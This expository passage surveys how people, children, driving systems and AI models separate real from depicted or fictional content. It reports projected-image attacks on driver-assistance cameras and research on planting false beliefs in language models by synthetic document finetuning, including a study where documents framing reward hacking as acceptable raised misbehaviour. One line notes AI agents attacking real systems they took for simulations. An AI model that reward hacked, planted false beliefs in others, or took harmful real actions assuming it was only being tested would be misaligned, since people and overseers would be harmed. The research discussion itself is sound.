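Later experiments found exceptions. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) pointed out that in Gilbert's first experiment, learning that a statement was false told people almost nothing. If an unknown word doesn't mean "star", it could mean anything else. They used statements about people in photographs and found that interruptions did not have this effect when knowing a statement was false was informative. For example, learning that a man doesn't own a television suggests something about how he lives.

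Prior knowledge can also help people reject false statements. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) found that interruptions didn't stop people from rejecting statements, such as "soft soap is edible", that contradicted what they firmly knew. People apparently check such statements quickly, as part of understanding them.

So Gilbert's claim probably doesn't hold for all understanding. His results also fit a weaker claim, that people treat a statement as true by default when they can't remember whether it was true or false. Someone who remembers that a word was said to mean "star", but not whether the signal was "true" or "false", may reasonably guess "true", because most of what people tell them is true. On this view, the error comes from that later guess, and the person may not have believed the statement when they first read it.

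The philosopher Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, considers whether Spinoza's account could also explain imagination's effects on belief. On that account, someone who imagines breaking a window briefly accepts that they did, and usually rejects the idea almost at once. The small average changes in the childhood experiments would then come from incomplete rejections. But familiarity explains the same results without assuming this brief acceptance.

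### How people mostly keep fact and fiction apart

Despite these errors, readers of Harry Potter don't try to enrol at his school. The source-monitoring framework only partly explains this, because an invented event and a real one can leave very similar memories. Gander and colleagues cite research in which people pictured the events of similar stories equally clearly whether the stories were labelled as fact or as fiction. Pretend play is even more like reality, since the players actually move and speak. Someone who remembers a fantasy role-play has to know that they really hid in a forest but did not really assassinate a king.

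Gander and colleagues propose that people use three methods:

| Method | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about content | Brooms can't fly, so the memory must come from fiction | The fiction is realistic |
| Source monitoring | "I read that in a novel, sitting in that armchair" | The source is forgotten, or contains both fact and fiction |
| A link to the concept of fiction | Santa Claus is fictional | The link is weak or was never made |

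Earlier research had proposed only source monitoring as the way people tell fiction from fact, but neither source monitoring nor reasoning about content explains every case. Most adults know at once that unicorns are fictional, even though they can't say where they first learned about them and a horse with a horn isn't physically impossible. Gander and colleagues think that when people first learn something fictional, they link the memory to the concept of fiction without noticing. If there is no link, they treat the information as factual, which is close to the weaker version of Gilbert's claim.

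This link is a kind of stored label, which the source-monitoring framework does not use. The label can attach to a single character or event, so a person can remember that a detective is invented but the city he lives in is real. Stored labels also offer another explanation for the errors Marsh's readers made. The readers may have remembered that they had read a story, but never linked the claim about an ocean to fiction because it sounded like background information.

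The proposal makes testable predictions. If people store fictional status separately, someone should be able to forget where they learned something and still remember that it was invented. Distracting people while they learn should weaken the link, whereas distracting them later should mainly affect slow reasoning about content. Gander and colleagues present these as hypotheses and report no experiments of their own. The unicorn example shows that people can know something is fictional without remembering the source, but they might work this out each time from general knowledge about animals.

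### What children know about fantasy

Jacqueline Woolley argued in 1997 that children are not fundamentally different from adults in how they tell fantasy from reality, though psychologists once commonly thought that young children confuse the two. Adults also hold magical beliefs and get frightened by films, and children who pretend that a banana is a telephone don't expect it to ring. Children start to pretend at around 12 months, and their pretending grows more complex between the ages of about three and five.

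Children also use evidence to decide what is real. Woolley and Jennifer Van Reet (2006) described unfamiliar things, such as "surnits", to children aged about four to six. The children were more likely to think these things existed if the description connected them with science, such as doctors, than if it connected them with fantasy, such as ghosts. Adults do much the same when they read about an unfamiliar particle in a science magazine.

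Many of children's mistakes come from lacking knowledge about the world. A five-year-old who believes in Santa Claus has heard about him from trusted adults, has found presents in the morning, and may have met someone dressed as him, so the belief is fairly reasonable. Children can also be too sceptical. In a study by Woolley and Victoria Cox, even three-year-olds mostly denied that storybook characters were real, and older children were more likely than younger ones to accept that the events in realistic stories could happen. In signal detection terms, younger children may sometimes demand too much evidence before they answer "real".

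Gander and colleagues suggest that the ability to link something to the concept of fiction develops early, because it takes little knowledge or deliberate reasoning. The things a child links to fiction would then change with age. A child who learns the truth about Santa Claus already understands what an invented character is, and only has to recognize that Santa is one.

### Why readers should learn from novels

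A reader who refused to believe anything in a novel would avoid errors about oceans but would also miss much that is true. Gander and colleagues point out that an invented story can include a real president, follow real laws of cause and effect, and have characters who react as real people would. Someone who reads *Moby-Dick* can learn how whalers cut up a whale without believing that Captain Ahab existed.

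Suppose a novel makes 40 claims that are new to a reader, and 36 are true. A reader who accepts them all gains 36 true beliefs and four false ones, while a reader who rejects them all gains none. Accepting them all is better unless a false belief does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. Marsh's experiments can't show how often ordinary novels mislead people, because the researchers planted the errors in the stories.

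Novels also teach less definite things, such as how jealousy can make a person behave or what it might be like to lose a job in a small town. Some psychologists think fiction is particularly good for learning to understand other people, because readers can explore difficult situations safely. But people can also pick up attitudes this way. Gander and colleagues give the examples of a reader who comes to think mental illness is contagious and a viewer of cartoons who comes to think violence rarely causes serious injury. Both could happen even if the person always remembers that the story was invented.

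So the best policy is to judge each of a novel's claims separately, but readers are worst at this on subjects they know least about. Someone who knows a lot about whaling can spot Melville's mistakes, while a beginner has to trust him or look things up. Some historical novelists end with a note listing what they changed. The note helps only if readers who recall one of those details months later also remember that it was changed.

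## Pictures, screens and generated video

A driver who passes a bus stop with a poster of a child on it should recognise the child but not brake. The driver needs to know whether a child is standing there now. Deciding whether the picture is fiction wouldn't settle this, because the child in the photograph may well exist. Better recognition wouldn't settle it either, because a sharper photograph only makes the pictured child easier to recognise.

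### Babies who reach for photographs

In 1998 Judy DeLoache and colleagues gave nine-month-old babies realistic photographs of objects. According to *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, the babies touched the depicted objects as if they were real and tried to pick them up off the page. Babies in the United States and Ivory Coast behaved the same way.

These babies could tell a picture from a real object. Shuwairi (2010) notes that babies who can choose between an object and a picture of it nearly always reach for the object. They also touch line drawings less often than photographs. They seem to explore pictures because they aren't sure what pictures are.

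Later experiments cast doubt on how often babies try to pick up pictured objects. In *To Grasp or Not to Grasp* (2012), nine-month-olds mostly rubbed or patted whatever they got, including blank pages. They grasped at photographs more than at outlines or blank pages, but only 24% of them grasped exclusively at photographs. *A Picture You Can Handle* describes an experiment that put objects and photographs under clear plastic, so both felt the same. Babies rubbed and patted the two about equally, but grasped and scratched more at the objects. So nine-month-olds already treat pictures somewhat differently from objects, and DeLoache's babies may mostly have been investigating the pictures.

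By 19 months, children tend to point at pictures instead of handling them. DeLoache and colleagues thought children learn from experience that a picture is both an object and a representation of something else. *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space* gives a rough timeline. Babies recognise a photograph of their mother by three months, but they can't use a picture to identify a particular object until about 15 months. By the age of two, children who learn a new word from a drawing of an unfamiliar object prefer to apply the word to the object itself rather than the drawing. Children therefore recognise pictures about a year before they understand how pictures relate to things.

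### Cars that braked for pictures

Driver-assistance systems use *object detectors*, programs that find and label things such as pedestrians in a camera image. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues reported that two commercial systems from Tesla and Mobileye reacted to projected or displayed images as if they were real objects, and that one car braked for a picture of a pedestrian.

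The detector had recognised the person correctly. It had learned from labelled images what people and signs look like, and a good picture has the same outline and colours as the real thing. The training images didn't include pictures of people labelled as pictures, so the detector hadn't learned to treat pictures and real people differently. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but the researchers found that such systems give the camera priority over the other sensors to avoid missing a real pedestrian. Hitting a child is far worse than braking for a poster, which in signal detection terms is a reason to set a low criterion.

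Nassi and colleagues proposed a second check, called GhostBusters, for each road sign the detector finds. It uses four small neural networks, each given a different kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the network receives | What can give a projected sign away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign cut out | Signs don't normally appear there |
| Surface | The sign alone, in colour | Bricks or leaves show through it |
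| Light | The brightness of each point on the sign | It is brighter than a sign that only reflects light |
| Depth | How each part of the image moves as the car drives | Everything on a flat surface moves together |

The depth network needs no depth sensor, because near things move across a camera's view faster than distant ones. Depth is more useful for detecting projected pedestrians than projected signs, since real signs are flat too. A fifth network combines the internal activations of the other four to classify the sign as real or not. The combination matters because the four disagreed about 90% of the test images.

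At a threshold that rejected no real signs in the test, the check caught 99.4% of projected signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Seven existing sign detectors accepted about 90% of projected signs on average without the check, and less than 1% with it.

These results are good but narrow. The researchers collected their images at night, with projections onto nine surfaces, so the check might do worse on printed posters in daylight. The test set had only 5,108 images. Even if all of them had been real signs and the check had accepted every one, it could still wrongly reject up to about one real sign in 1,700, and cars pass millions of signs.

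### A road printed on a wall

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven newer driving models in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a large wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The car should stop and wait. The four models best at ordinary driving had nearly perfect scores on the same routes without the wall and scored zero with it. One of them, SimLingo, steered along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle pictured there.

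The photograph doesn't fully explain the low scores. PlanT 2.0 also scored zero, even though it gets object positions directly from the simulator and never sees the photograph. TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner that measures distance, didn't react to the wall either. The models also did badly when trucks or hay bales blocked the road. Apparently none of them had properly learned to stop and wait at a blocked road, and the photograph made some of them even more likely to keep driving.

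*Fail2Drive* also includes the opposite case, in which the car should drive past pictures of a child or a red light on advertisements and bus stops. The results combine these pictures with other harmless distractions, such as roadworks in another lane. The four best models handled this group well, with one improving slightly and the worst losing about 14% of its score. A model that ignores anything unfamiliar would also do well here, but it would drive into the wall. To test whether a model can tell pictures from real things, researchers need to compare its reactions to a real child and a printed one in the same place.

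### Mirrors

Mirrors are harder in some ways, because what they reflect is usually real and present but isn't where it appears to be. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,011 photographs with mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces, and wrote 14,140 questions about them to test ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 40.1% right overall. People got 85% from the photographs alone, and guessing would give 14.1%.

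One task was to say whether an object was visible directly, only in a reflection, or both. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 37.4% and people scored 85.1%, even though the models received outlines of the reflective surfaces. A model got credit for an object only if it answered three related questions about it correctly. If the three answers were independent, the scores would correspond to about 72% right on each question for Gemini and about 95% for people, which is a smaller but still large gap.

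Yin and colleagues also provided depth measurements. A depth sensor measures the whole path of the light, to the mirror and on to the object, so it places a reflected chair somewhere behind the wall. With these measurements, people's overall accuracy rose from 85% to 90.7%. But the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 52.6% to 36% on whether moving in a given direction risked a collision, where guessing gives 33.3%. Depth measurements can expose a flat projection but make a reflection look more real, so they are useful only to a system that can tell when they are misleading.

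Newer models may be getting better at some of this. When asked how to move towards an object or get a better view of it, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right action 39.6% of the time, while none of the other models tested exceeded 15%. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

Some apparent mistakes come from ambiguous questions. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) discusses a picture in which several cars take up equal areas but seem to be at different distances. If someone asks which car is largest, the right answer is "they are all the same" if the question is about the flat image, but "the farthest one" if it is about the cars depicted. A test of depiction has to specify which of these is being asked about.

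### How a video model learns

Video models meet the problem during training, because footage from the internet mixes recordings with feature films, animation and games. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) gives a detailed account of how such a model learns. The model receives the first frame of a clip and a caption, and has to produce the rest. Another network first compresses the clip into a list of numbers, z₀. Training then mixes in random noise, ε:

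z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The model is given the noisy version and must predict the difference v = ε − z₀, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. For example, if a number in the clip is 2, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the right answer is −3. Subtracting τ times that answer from the mixture recovers the original, since 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2. To make a new video, the model starts with the first frame and pure noise for everything after it, then removes the noise in steps.

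This calculation doesn't depend on where the clip came from. Suppose 100 training clips fit the same first frame and caption, which describes someone dropping a phone. In 80 of them, all recordings of real events, the screen cracks. In the other 20, all scenes from comedies, the phone bounces back into the person's hand. A model that was ideal by the standard of its training would produce the bounce in about one video in five, even though real phones don't behave that way.

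If the two kinds of clip look different, the model can predict better by separating them. If the comedies have brighter colours, for example, it can learn that phones bounce in brightly coloured scenes. A video model could therefore learn both cartoon physics and real physics and use each in the right place, but it wouldn't need to learn which of them applies outside the videos. Language models trained with source labels have the same problem. And when a film's special effects look just like a recording, a video model has no visible clue to tell them apart.

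A video model's output can therefore depend on the kind of video requested. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on physical experiments, and its prompts now describe the scene as "a realistic scientific demonstration" to prevent cartoonish results. They also specify that nothing else happens in the scene. Before that was added, the model Wan 2.2 was given a prompt about a rubber duck sitting still on a table, and it generated a video in which a hand reached in and touched the duck. This is physically possible, and hands are presumably common in videos of toys, but it wouldn't have happened in the experiment.

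### What developers do about it

Developers can filter the footage they train on. *StrucPhysVideo* looks for clips that show a complete physical interaction, such as a gripper approaching, grasping and lifting a cup. If an edit cut straight from the cup on the table to the cup in the air, it would teach the model that cups can rise without being lifted. The filter also has to distinguish things in the scene, such as the label on a bottle, from things added to the picture, such as a banner laid over the video. Rejecting every clip with text in it would lose good footage.

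Detailed captions also help. A stationary cup moves across the picture when the camera turns, so the team's captions describe the camera's movement separately from the objects' movement. They also give the order of events and mark when things touch or change shape.

A more direct approach would be to label each clip as a recording, an animation or a game, much as Gao and colleagues put web addresses before text. Developers would have to add these labels when they collect the clips, because clips are becoming harder to tell apart by eye. *RealMaster* (2026) describes a method that turns game engine output into photorealistic video while keeping the structure of the scene. Anyone sorting such clips later could easily mistake them for recordings.

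Some developers add rendered footage on purpose. *Alice v1* (2026) trained a video model on about 130,000 videos that it classes as real data, along with a larger number generated by another model. The "real" data includes about 35,000 game recordings and 25,000 clips of computer-generated effects, so "real" here mostly means not generated by a video model. The argument for using game footage is that game engines follow known mechanical rules, and *Alice v1* reports that training on it also made the physics of realistic scenes more plausible.

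*GTASA* (2026) supports part of this argument. Its clips come from a game engine, and human raters judged them far more physically valid than videos that a leading commercial model generated from the same descriptions. The generated videos sometimes duplicated people and made objects vanish. The game clips were also better than real footage for teaching models to describe videos. But *Exploring the Role of Synthetic Data Augmentation in Controllable Human-Centric Video Generation* (2026) found that while some synthetic clips helped a video model, too many, or poor ones, brought no further gain.

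Rendered footage can show accurate physics, just as a novel can contain true claims about whaling. Removing all of it would therefore discard good examples of falling and colliding objects, but keeping all of it would include scenes in which the designers changed the physics for fun.

### What the physics benchmarks measure

*Physics-IQ Verified* uses 66 real experiments with things like falling objects, liquids, heat, light and magnets. Each was filmed twice from three angles for the original benchmark. A model gets the start of a recording, or a single frame, and generates the next five seconds. The benchmark then compares the result with what really happened, including where, when and how much things moved.

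Even real experiments vary from one take to the next, so the match between two real takes sets the standard. If movement in the model's video overlaps with movement in the recording by 0.3, and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the model scores 0.3/0.6, or 50%, on that measure. The final score averages four such measures, each capped at 100%.

*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) reports a score of 40.4% for the model LingBot-Video. By September, *StrucPhysVideo* had reached 45.5%, the highest of 17 models. By this measure, the best model's videos were still less than half as close to the recordings as a repeat of the same experiment was.

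The score depends on more than physics. Rädsch and colleagues checked the original benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. Their corrections changed the ranking of the six models they tested, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. OpenAI's Sora 2 improved partly because the new prompts stopped it from moving the camera. *PVBench* (October 2026) still describes the physical plausibility of generated video as "poorly measured" and proposes 46 separate measurements.

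A low score also doesn't show why a model went wrong. If a ball in its video bounces too high, the model may have learned the bounce from cartoons, or it may never have learned how balls bounce. Better physics data would help if the model never learned how balls bounce, but a clearer prompt might be enough if it was following cartoons.

### Whether acting in the world settles it

These systems may get confused because they only watch. Someone who can also act could walk past a poster and see that the child on it never shows another side, or touch a photograph and feel paper, as DeLoache's babies did.

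Actions also explain events that footage leaves unclear. In an example from *StrucPhysVideo*, a robot moves a cup across a table by sliding or lifting it, and the end result can look the same either way. The team therefore trained a second version of the model on robot video with 15 recorded commands per second, which give the position, angle and grip of each arm. If the commands describe a lift but the model's video shows the cup sliding, the video is wrong.

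But simulators respond to actions too. A player who turns left in a video game sees the view turn, and the driving models in *Fail2Drive* steered and braked in a simulated world. The second version of *StrucPhysVideo* is also a simulator, because it takes robot commands and generates what the robot would see. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of models that handle video and action together, is intended to provide better training environments in which what an agent sees depends on what it does.

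Bayes' rule gives the value of an action as evidence:

odds of real after acting = odds before × P(response | action, real) / P(response | action, simulated)

Suppose a push knocks over a real cup nine times in ten, but a simulated one only six times in ten. Each time the cup falls, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 1.5, so after five falls in a row they are about 7.6 times as high. If the simulator responds exactly as the world would, pushing the cup never changes the odds. Acting therefore doesn't remove the limit that Gershman's discriminator faces when simulated data become perfect.

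Today's simulators are far from perfect, so the results of an agent's actions are often evidence of whether it is in one. But to use that evidence, the agent also has to know how real cups behave. A robot trained only in the simulator would expect cups to fall six times in ten, and would find the real world strange.

A simulator can respond to every action and still teach little about the real world. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated environment should "not only work" but also resemble its target. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), researchers trained robots on 50 real demonstrations of tasks such as stacking blocks, with or without 100 simulated ones. The robots succeeded in 44 of 90 attempts without the simulated demonstrations and 43 with them. A second set of results was just as close, at 56 and 57.

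*A Picture You Can Handle* found that babies treat images on a touch screen more like photographs than like objects, even though a touch screen reacts to a finger and a photograph doesn't. So even babies seem to need more than a reaction before they treat something as a real object. A reaction is good evidence of a real object only if the object would react in that way.

Some tests are also much safer than others. A driver who suspects that the road ahead is a picture on a wall can slow down and watch how it changes as the car gets closer. Driving on at full speed would settle the question too, but the car would crash if the driver was right. Safe tests also matter on computer networks, where some AI agents attacked real systems that they took for simulated ones.

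## Training a language model on documents that say they are false

A language model training on text can't touch an object to check whether it is real. If developers want the model to learn about a false story without believing it, the obvious method is to attach a notice saying the story is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* and found that the notices had surprisingly little effect. The experiment was a secondary part of their study of how to deliberately plant false beliefs in a model and how deeply the model holds them.

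### How to plant a false claim

The method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which means further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Slocum and colleagues mostly applied it to Llama 3.3, in four steps:

1. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One such world has bakers baking cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and the description covers the reasons and consequences.
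2. Another language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train Llama to predict all this text, much as in its original training. Each synthetic document begins with a fixed tag, which the model sees but doesn't have to predict. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

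They planted 24 false claims, which they divided into four classes by how much each claim conflicts with what the model already knows.

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, because the model's original training data ended before then |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts news reports, but could easily have happened |
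| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Blatant | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

### Three marks of belief

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a planted claim to the extent that the claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They looked for three signs of this and compared their method with two others: prompting the model to convince it of the claim, and directly editing the weights that store a fact.

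The first mark is that the model uses the claim in related tasks. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Ovens wear out faster at higher temperatures, so a model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should estimate a higher budget. Both the trained models and the prompted ones used the planted claims in such tasks, though they used blatantly false claims less, and editing the weights mostly failed to produce this effect.

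The second mark is that the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave in, while the trained ones mostly kept their beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One model noted that the common advice was 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

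Models were less consistent about blatantly false claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but said the law was false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text about it.

The third mark is that the model represents the claim internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. To test this, the researchers trained a *probe* to separate true statements from false. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. For most classes of claim, the probe tended to classify the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which soon abandoned the claim under pressure, so this probe can't show that a belief is deep.

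In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They trained a probe on these claims and on facts they had not planted, each time leaving out one claim to test it on. The probe caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model may not disbelieve even the claims the probe caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of those.

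So the method works best on claims the model doesn't already rate as unlikely. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before this training predicted much of the variation in success between claims (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). The results for events after the cutoff are therefore less impressive, since the model often already rated the false version as plausible.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a planted belief can pass these tests but fail to prevent misbehaviour after further training. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents presenting *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test, as acceptable behaviour that helps developers find the flaws. The model passed belief tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, and they then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded such cheating. Models that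 learn to cheat in this way can start to misbehave in other ways too. A prompt during training saying that cheating was fine prevented this, but the planted belief didn't. Models with the belief had misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without it.

In a second experiment, they planted a link between reward hacking and a style of moral reasoning that the model had not previously associated with it. This time the later training did bring out that style of reasoning. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They used only one model and one set of tasks, and whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values. Still, a belief can evidently pass the tests of depth and not have the expected effect when training continues.

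### Notices on the documents

Slocum and colleagues put notices at the top of every document to test how much the planted beliefs depended on the documents looking genuine. The short notice said that the document was synthetic and that someone had added it to training data to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false world and identified which parts were false. A third described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

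When the researchers showed the models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the content was false. Training on the same documents still gave the models the false beliefs. The notices weakened belief in the blatant claims but had little or no effect on the other three classes. Longer or more conspicuous notices didn't change this.

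Llama rated many of the documents without a warning as obviously machine-written, often nearly as strongly as those with one. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing their method before using the method on that model, but this didn't protect it either.

One variation did work. Instead of documents, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which an assistant answered as if the claim were true. A system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) listed the false facts, stated that they were false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they later removed the system prompt, the model answered truthfully. The format and the instruction both mattered:

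| | Notice that the content is false | Instruction to pretend it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker belief in blatant claims only | No belief in blatant claims, and weaker belief in others on at least one test |
| Conversations | Weaker belief in blatant claims only | No belief in any class of claim |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes training change how the model plays a role rather than how it answers sincerely, but they did not check this by looking inside the model. A simpler possibility is that the system prompt already contained the false answers, so the model could predict them without storing anything new. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the longer notice also summarised the false world and had little effect on plausible claims.

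A later experiment suggests that the instruction has to be present during training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) told a model to assert a false version of a news event and never admit that it was false. They removed this instruction from the resulting data before training Qwen3.6-27B on it, so nothing in the data explained the false answers. The trained models still gave the false version when asked about the event.

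A truth probe often still favoured the real event, which suggests that those models did not fully believe their answers. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false event had happened, the probe favoured the false event in most cases. Models that asserted the false event without fully believing it were also more likely to misbehave on unrelated questions. Training on the coherent world caused less of this misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 events.

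### How large the effect is

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested notices on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The notices came before and after each document and said in strong terms that its contents were imaginary. Penman then asked the model questions about the contents and counted the answers that treated the contents as false.

| Planted content | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
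| The singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

On average, the models treated the content as false in 15% of answers without notices and 9% with them. This difference comes almost entirely from the dentist, for whom the result without notices varied widely with the order of the documents, so it doesn't show that notices made things worse. But the notices clearly didn't protect the models. Three of the four rows concern people or things that don't exist, so the models had no earlier knowledge to set against the documents. The fourth, the Sheeran claim, seems blatantly false, but the notices still had no measurable effect. Slocum and colleagues found some effect on blatantly false claims in their larger model.

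The results resemble Gilbert's claim that people accept a statement as they understand it. But Gilbert's readers went wrong mainly when they were distracted, while the models went wrong even though every training document included the notice that it was false.

### Why training might discard the notice

One hypothesis is that training rewards the model for predicting the words of the claim and gives it no reason to store the notice with them. For a document with words x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces is:

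loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | notice, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a document contains the phrase "bake the cake at 450°F", and the model at first gives "450" a probability of 1%. That word adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only 0.1. The model could learn to give "450" a high probability whenever the subject is baking cakes, or only after a notice that the document is false. Both reduce the loss equally, because every document that says to bake cakes at 450°F carries such a notice.

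Text about baking cakes that says 350°F and has no notice would separate the two, but the 40,000 ordinary web pages presumably include very little of it. When someone later asks about cakes and includes no notice, a model that learned the first way answers "450°F".

The fixed tag in the standard method gives some support to this idea. The model learned to mention the planted claim less often when the tag was absent, so it can make a behaviour depend on a marker. The web pages had no tag and were about other things, so a model that kept mentioning cake temperatures would have predicted them badly. Nothing similar penalised the model for *believing* the claim when the tag was absent.

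Penman suggests another possible reason, that a notice has far fewer words than the document it describes. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because Slocum and colleagues' longer notices worked no better than their short ones.

Penman's remedies fit the first explanation better. In one, the model trains on both the documents and sample answers to questions about them. A copy of the model that had been told the content was fictional wrote those answers, so a model that treats the claims as true does badly on them during training. After this training, the model treated the content as false in 95% of answers about Sheeran and 100% of answers about the dentist.

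The other remedy is a set of small networks called Goggles. They alter the *gradient*, which determines how each weight changes during training. Penman trained them to push the model towards the answers of a copy that treated the content as fictional, then used them while training on new documents that had no notices. The models treated the content as false in 76% to 94% of answers, depending on the subject.

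A second version of the Goggles taught models that the content came from a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When these models rejected claims about the dentist, they named that source in 79% of their answers, but they never named it in answers to neutral questions. So even a small model's weights can store a claim together with its status and origin, though ordinary training on labelled documents doesn't seem to make them do so.

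These results don't prove the hypothesis. A direct test would keep the notices and vary only how much other text in the training data contradicts the claim.

### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn from a label how much to rely on a text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. If "xyz" replaced Cleopatra's name, a definition linking the two would be a tag followed by "xyz" and then "Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first.

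In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the people. The answers always matched definitions tagged A and never matched those tagged B. For example, if "xyz" was defined as a queen under tag A, the answers were correct for a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, some tagged A and some tagged B. It later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions were tagged A. It had learned more from definitions with the tag that had been reliable before, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

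The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. When asked directly who "xyz" was, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with tag A, which the researchers could not explain.

The model apparently did not store the tag as a label to look up later. In the standard version of the experiment, a probe couldn't detect from the model's activations which tag a string's definition had carried. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the first stage may have changed how the model learns, so that an update from a definition with tag A improves its answers to related questions more than an update from one with tag B does. Their measurements of the gradients fit this explanation, but they don't consider the question settled.

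This result is compatible with the failure of the notices. Tag B helped the model predict other text, because it signalled that the answers would not match the definitions, but the notices on the cake documents didn't help it predict anything outside those documents. The planted beliefs also came from thousands of documents that all agreed, whereas each definition was a single short statement. Finally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured whether the model learned more from one source than the other, not whether it rejected the unreliable one. In the first stage it learned something even from definitions with tag B.

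They also tried a version closer to a falsity notice, skipping the first stage and replacing the tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when the test asked for names, but not when it asked about facts, such as the country where the person had lived. An ordinary "not" therefore had only part of the effect it should have had.

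Slocum and colleagues looked for learned trust in their own setting by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, invented but believable, or missing altogether. This did not change how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the description of the false world and stated the claim clearly.

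*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in a model's context conflict, models prefer the more credible source, even when they have the option not to answer. The synthetic documents contained no such conflict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one, but that this might fail if the errors are consistent with each other. Synthetic document finetuning produces errors that are consistent in this way.

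### Web addresses as labels

Developers could instead label sources from the start of training, as Gao and colleagues did with web domains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses speed up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens reached the results that normally took 100 billion. Quality ratings and topic or format labels had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that fine-grained quality ratings do help, though coarse labels don't. This would also explain why specific topics such as "technology leader biography" worked for Gao and colleagues.

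A label that only separated fiction from non-fiction would be about as coarse as possible, so it probably wouldn't speed up training much. But these experiments measured how quickly models learn, and a label could affect what a model believes without making it learn any faster.

Labels may also help a model store useful knowledge instead of junk. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that mixing seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text cut how much useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Gao and colleagues report that putting a special token before the useful documents increased that amount. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that "useful" here meant that the subject came up often, so the token also helped the model predict other text.

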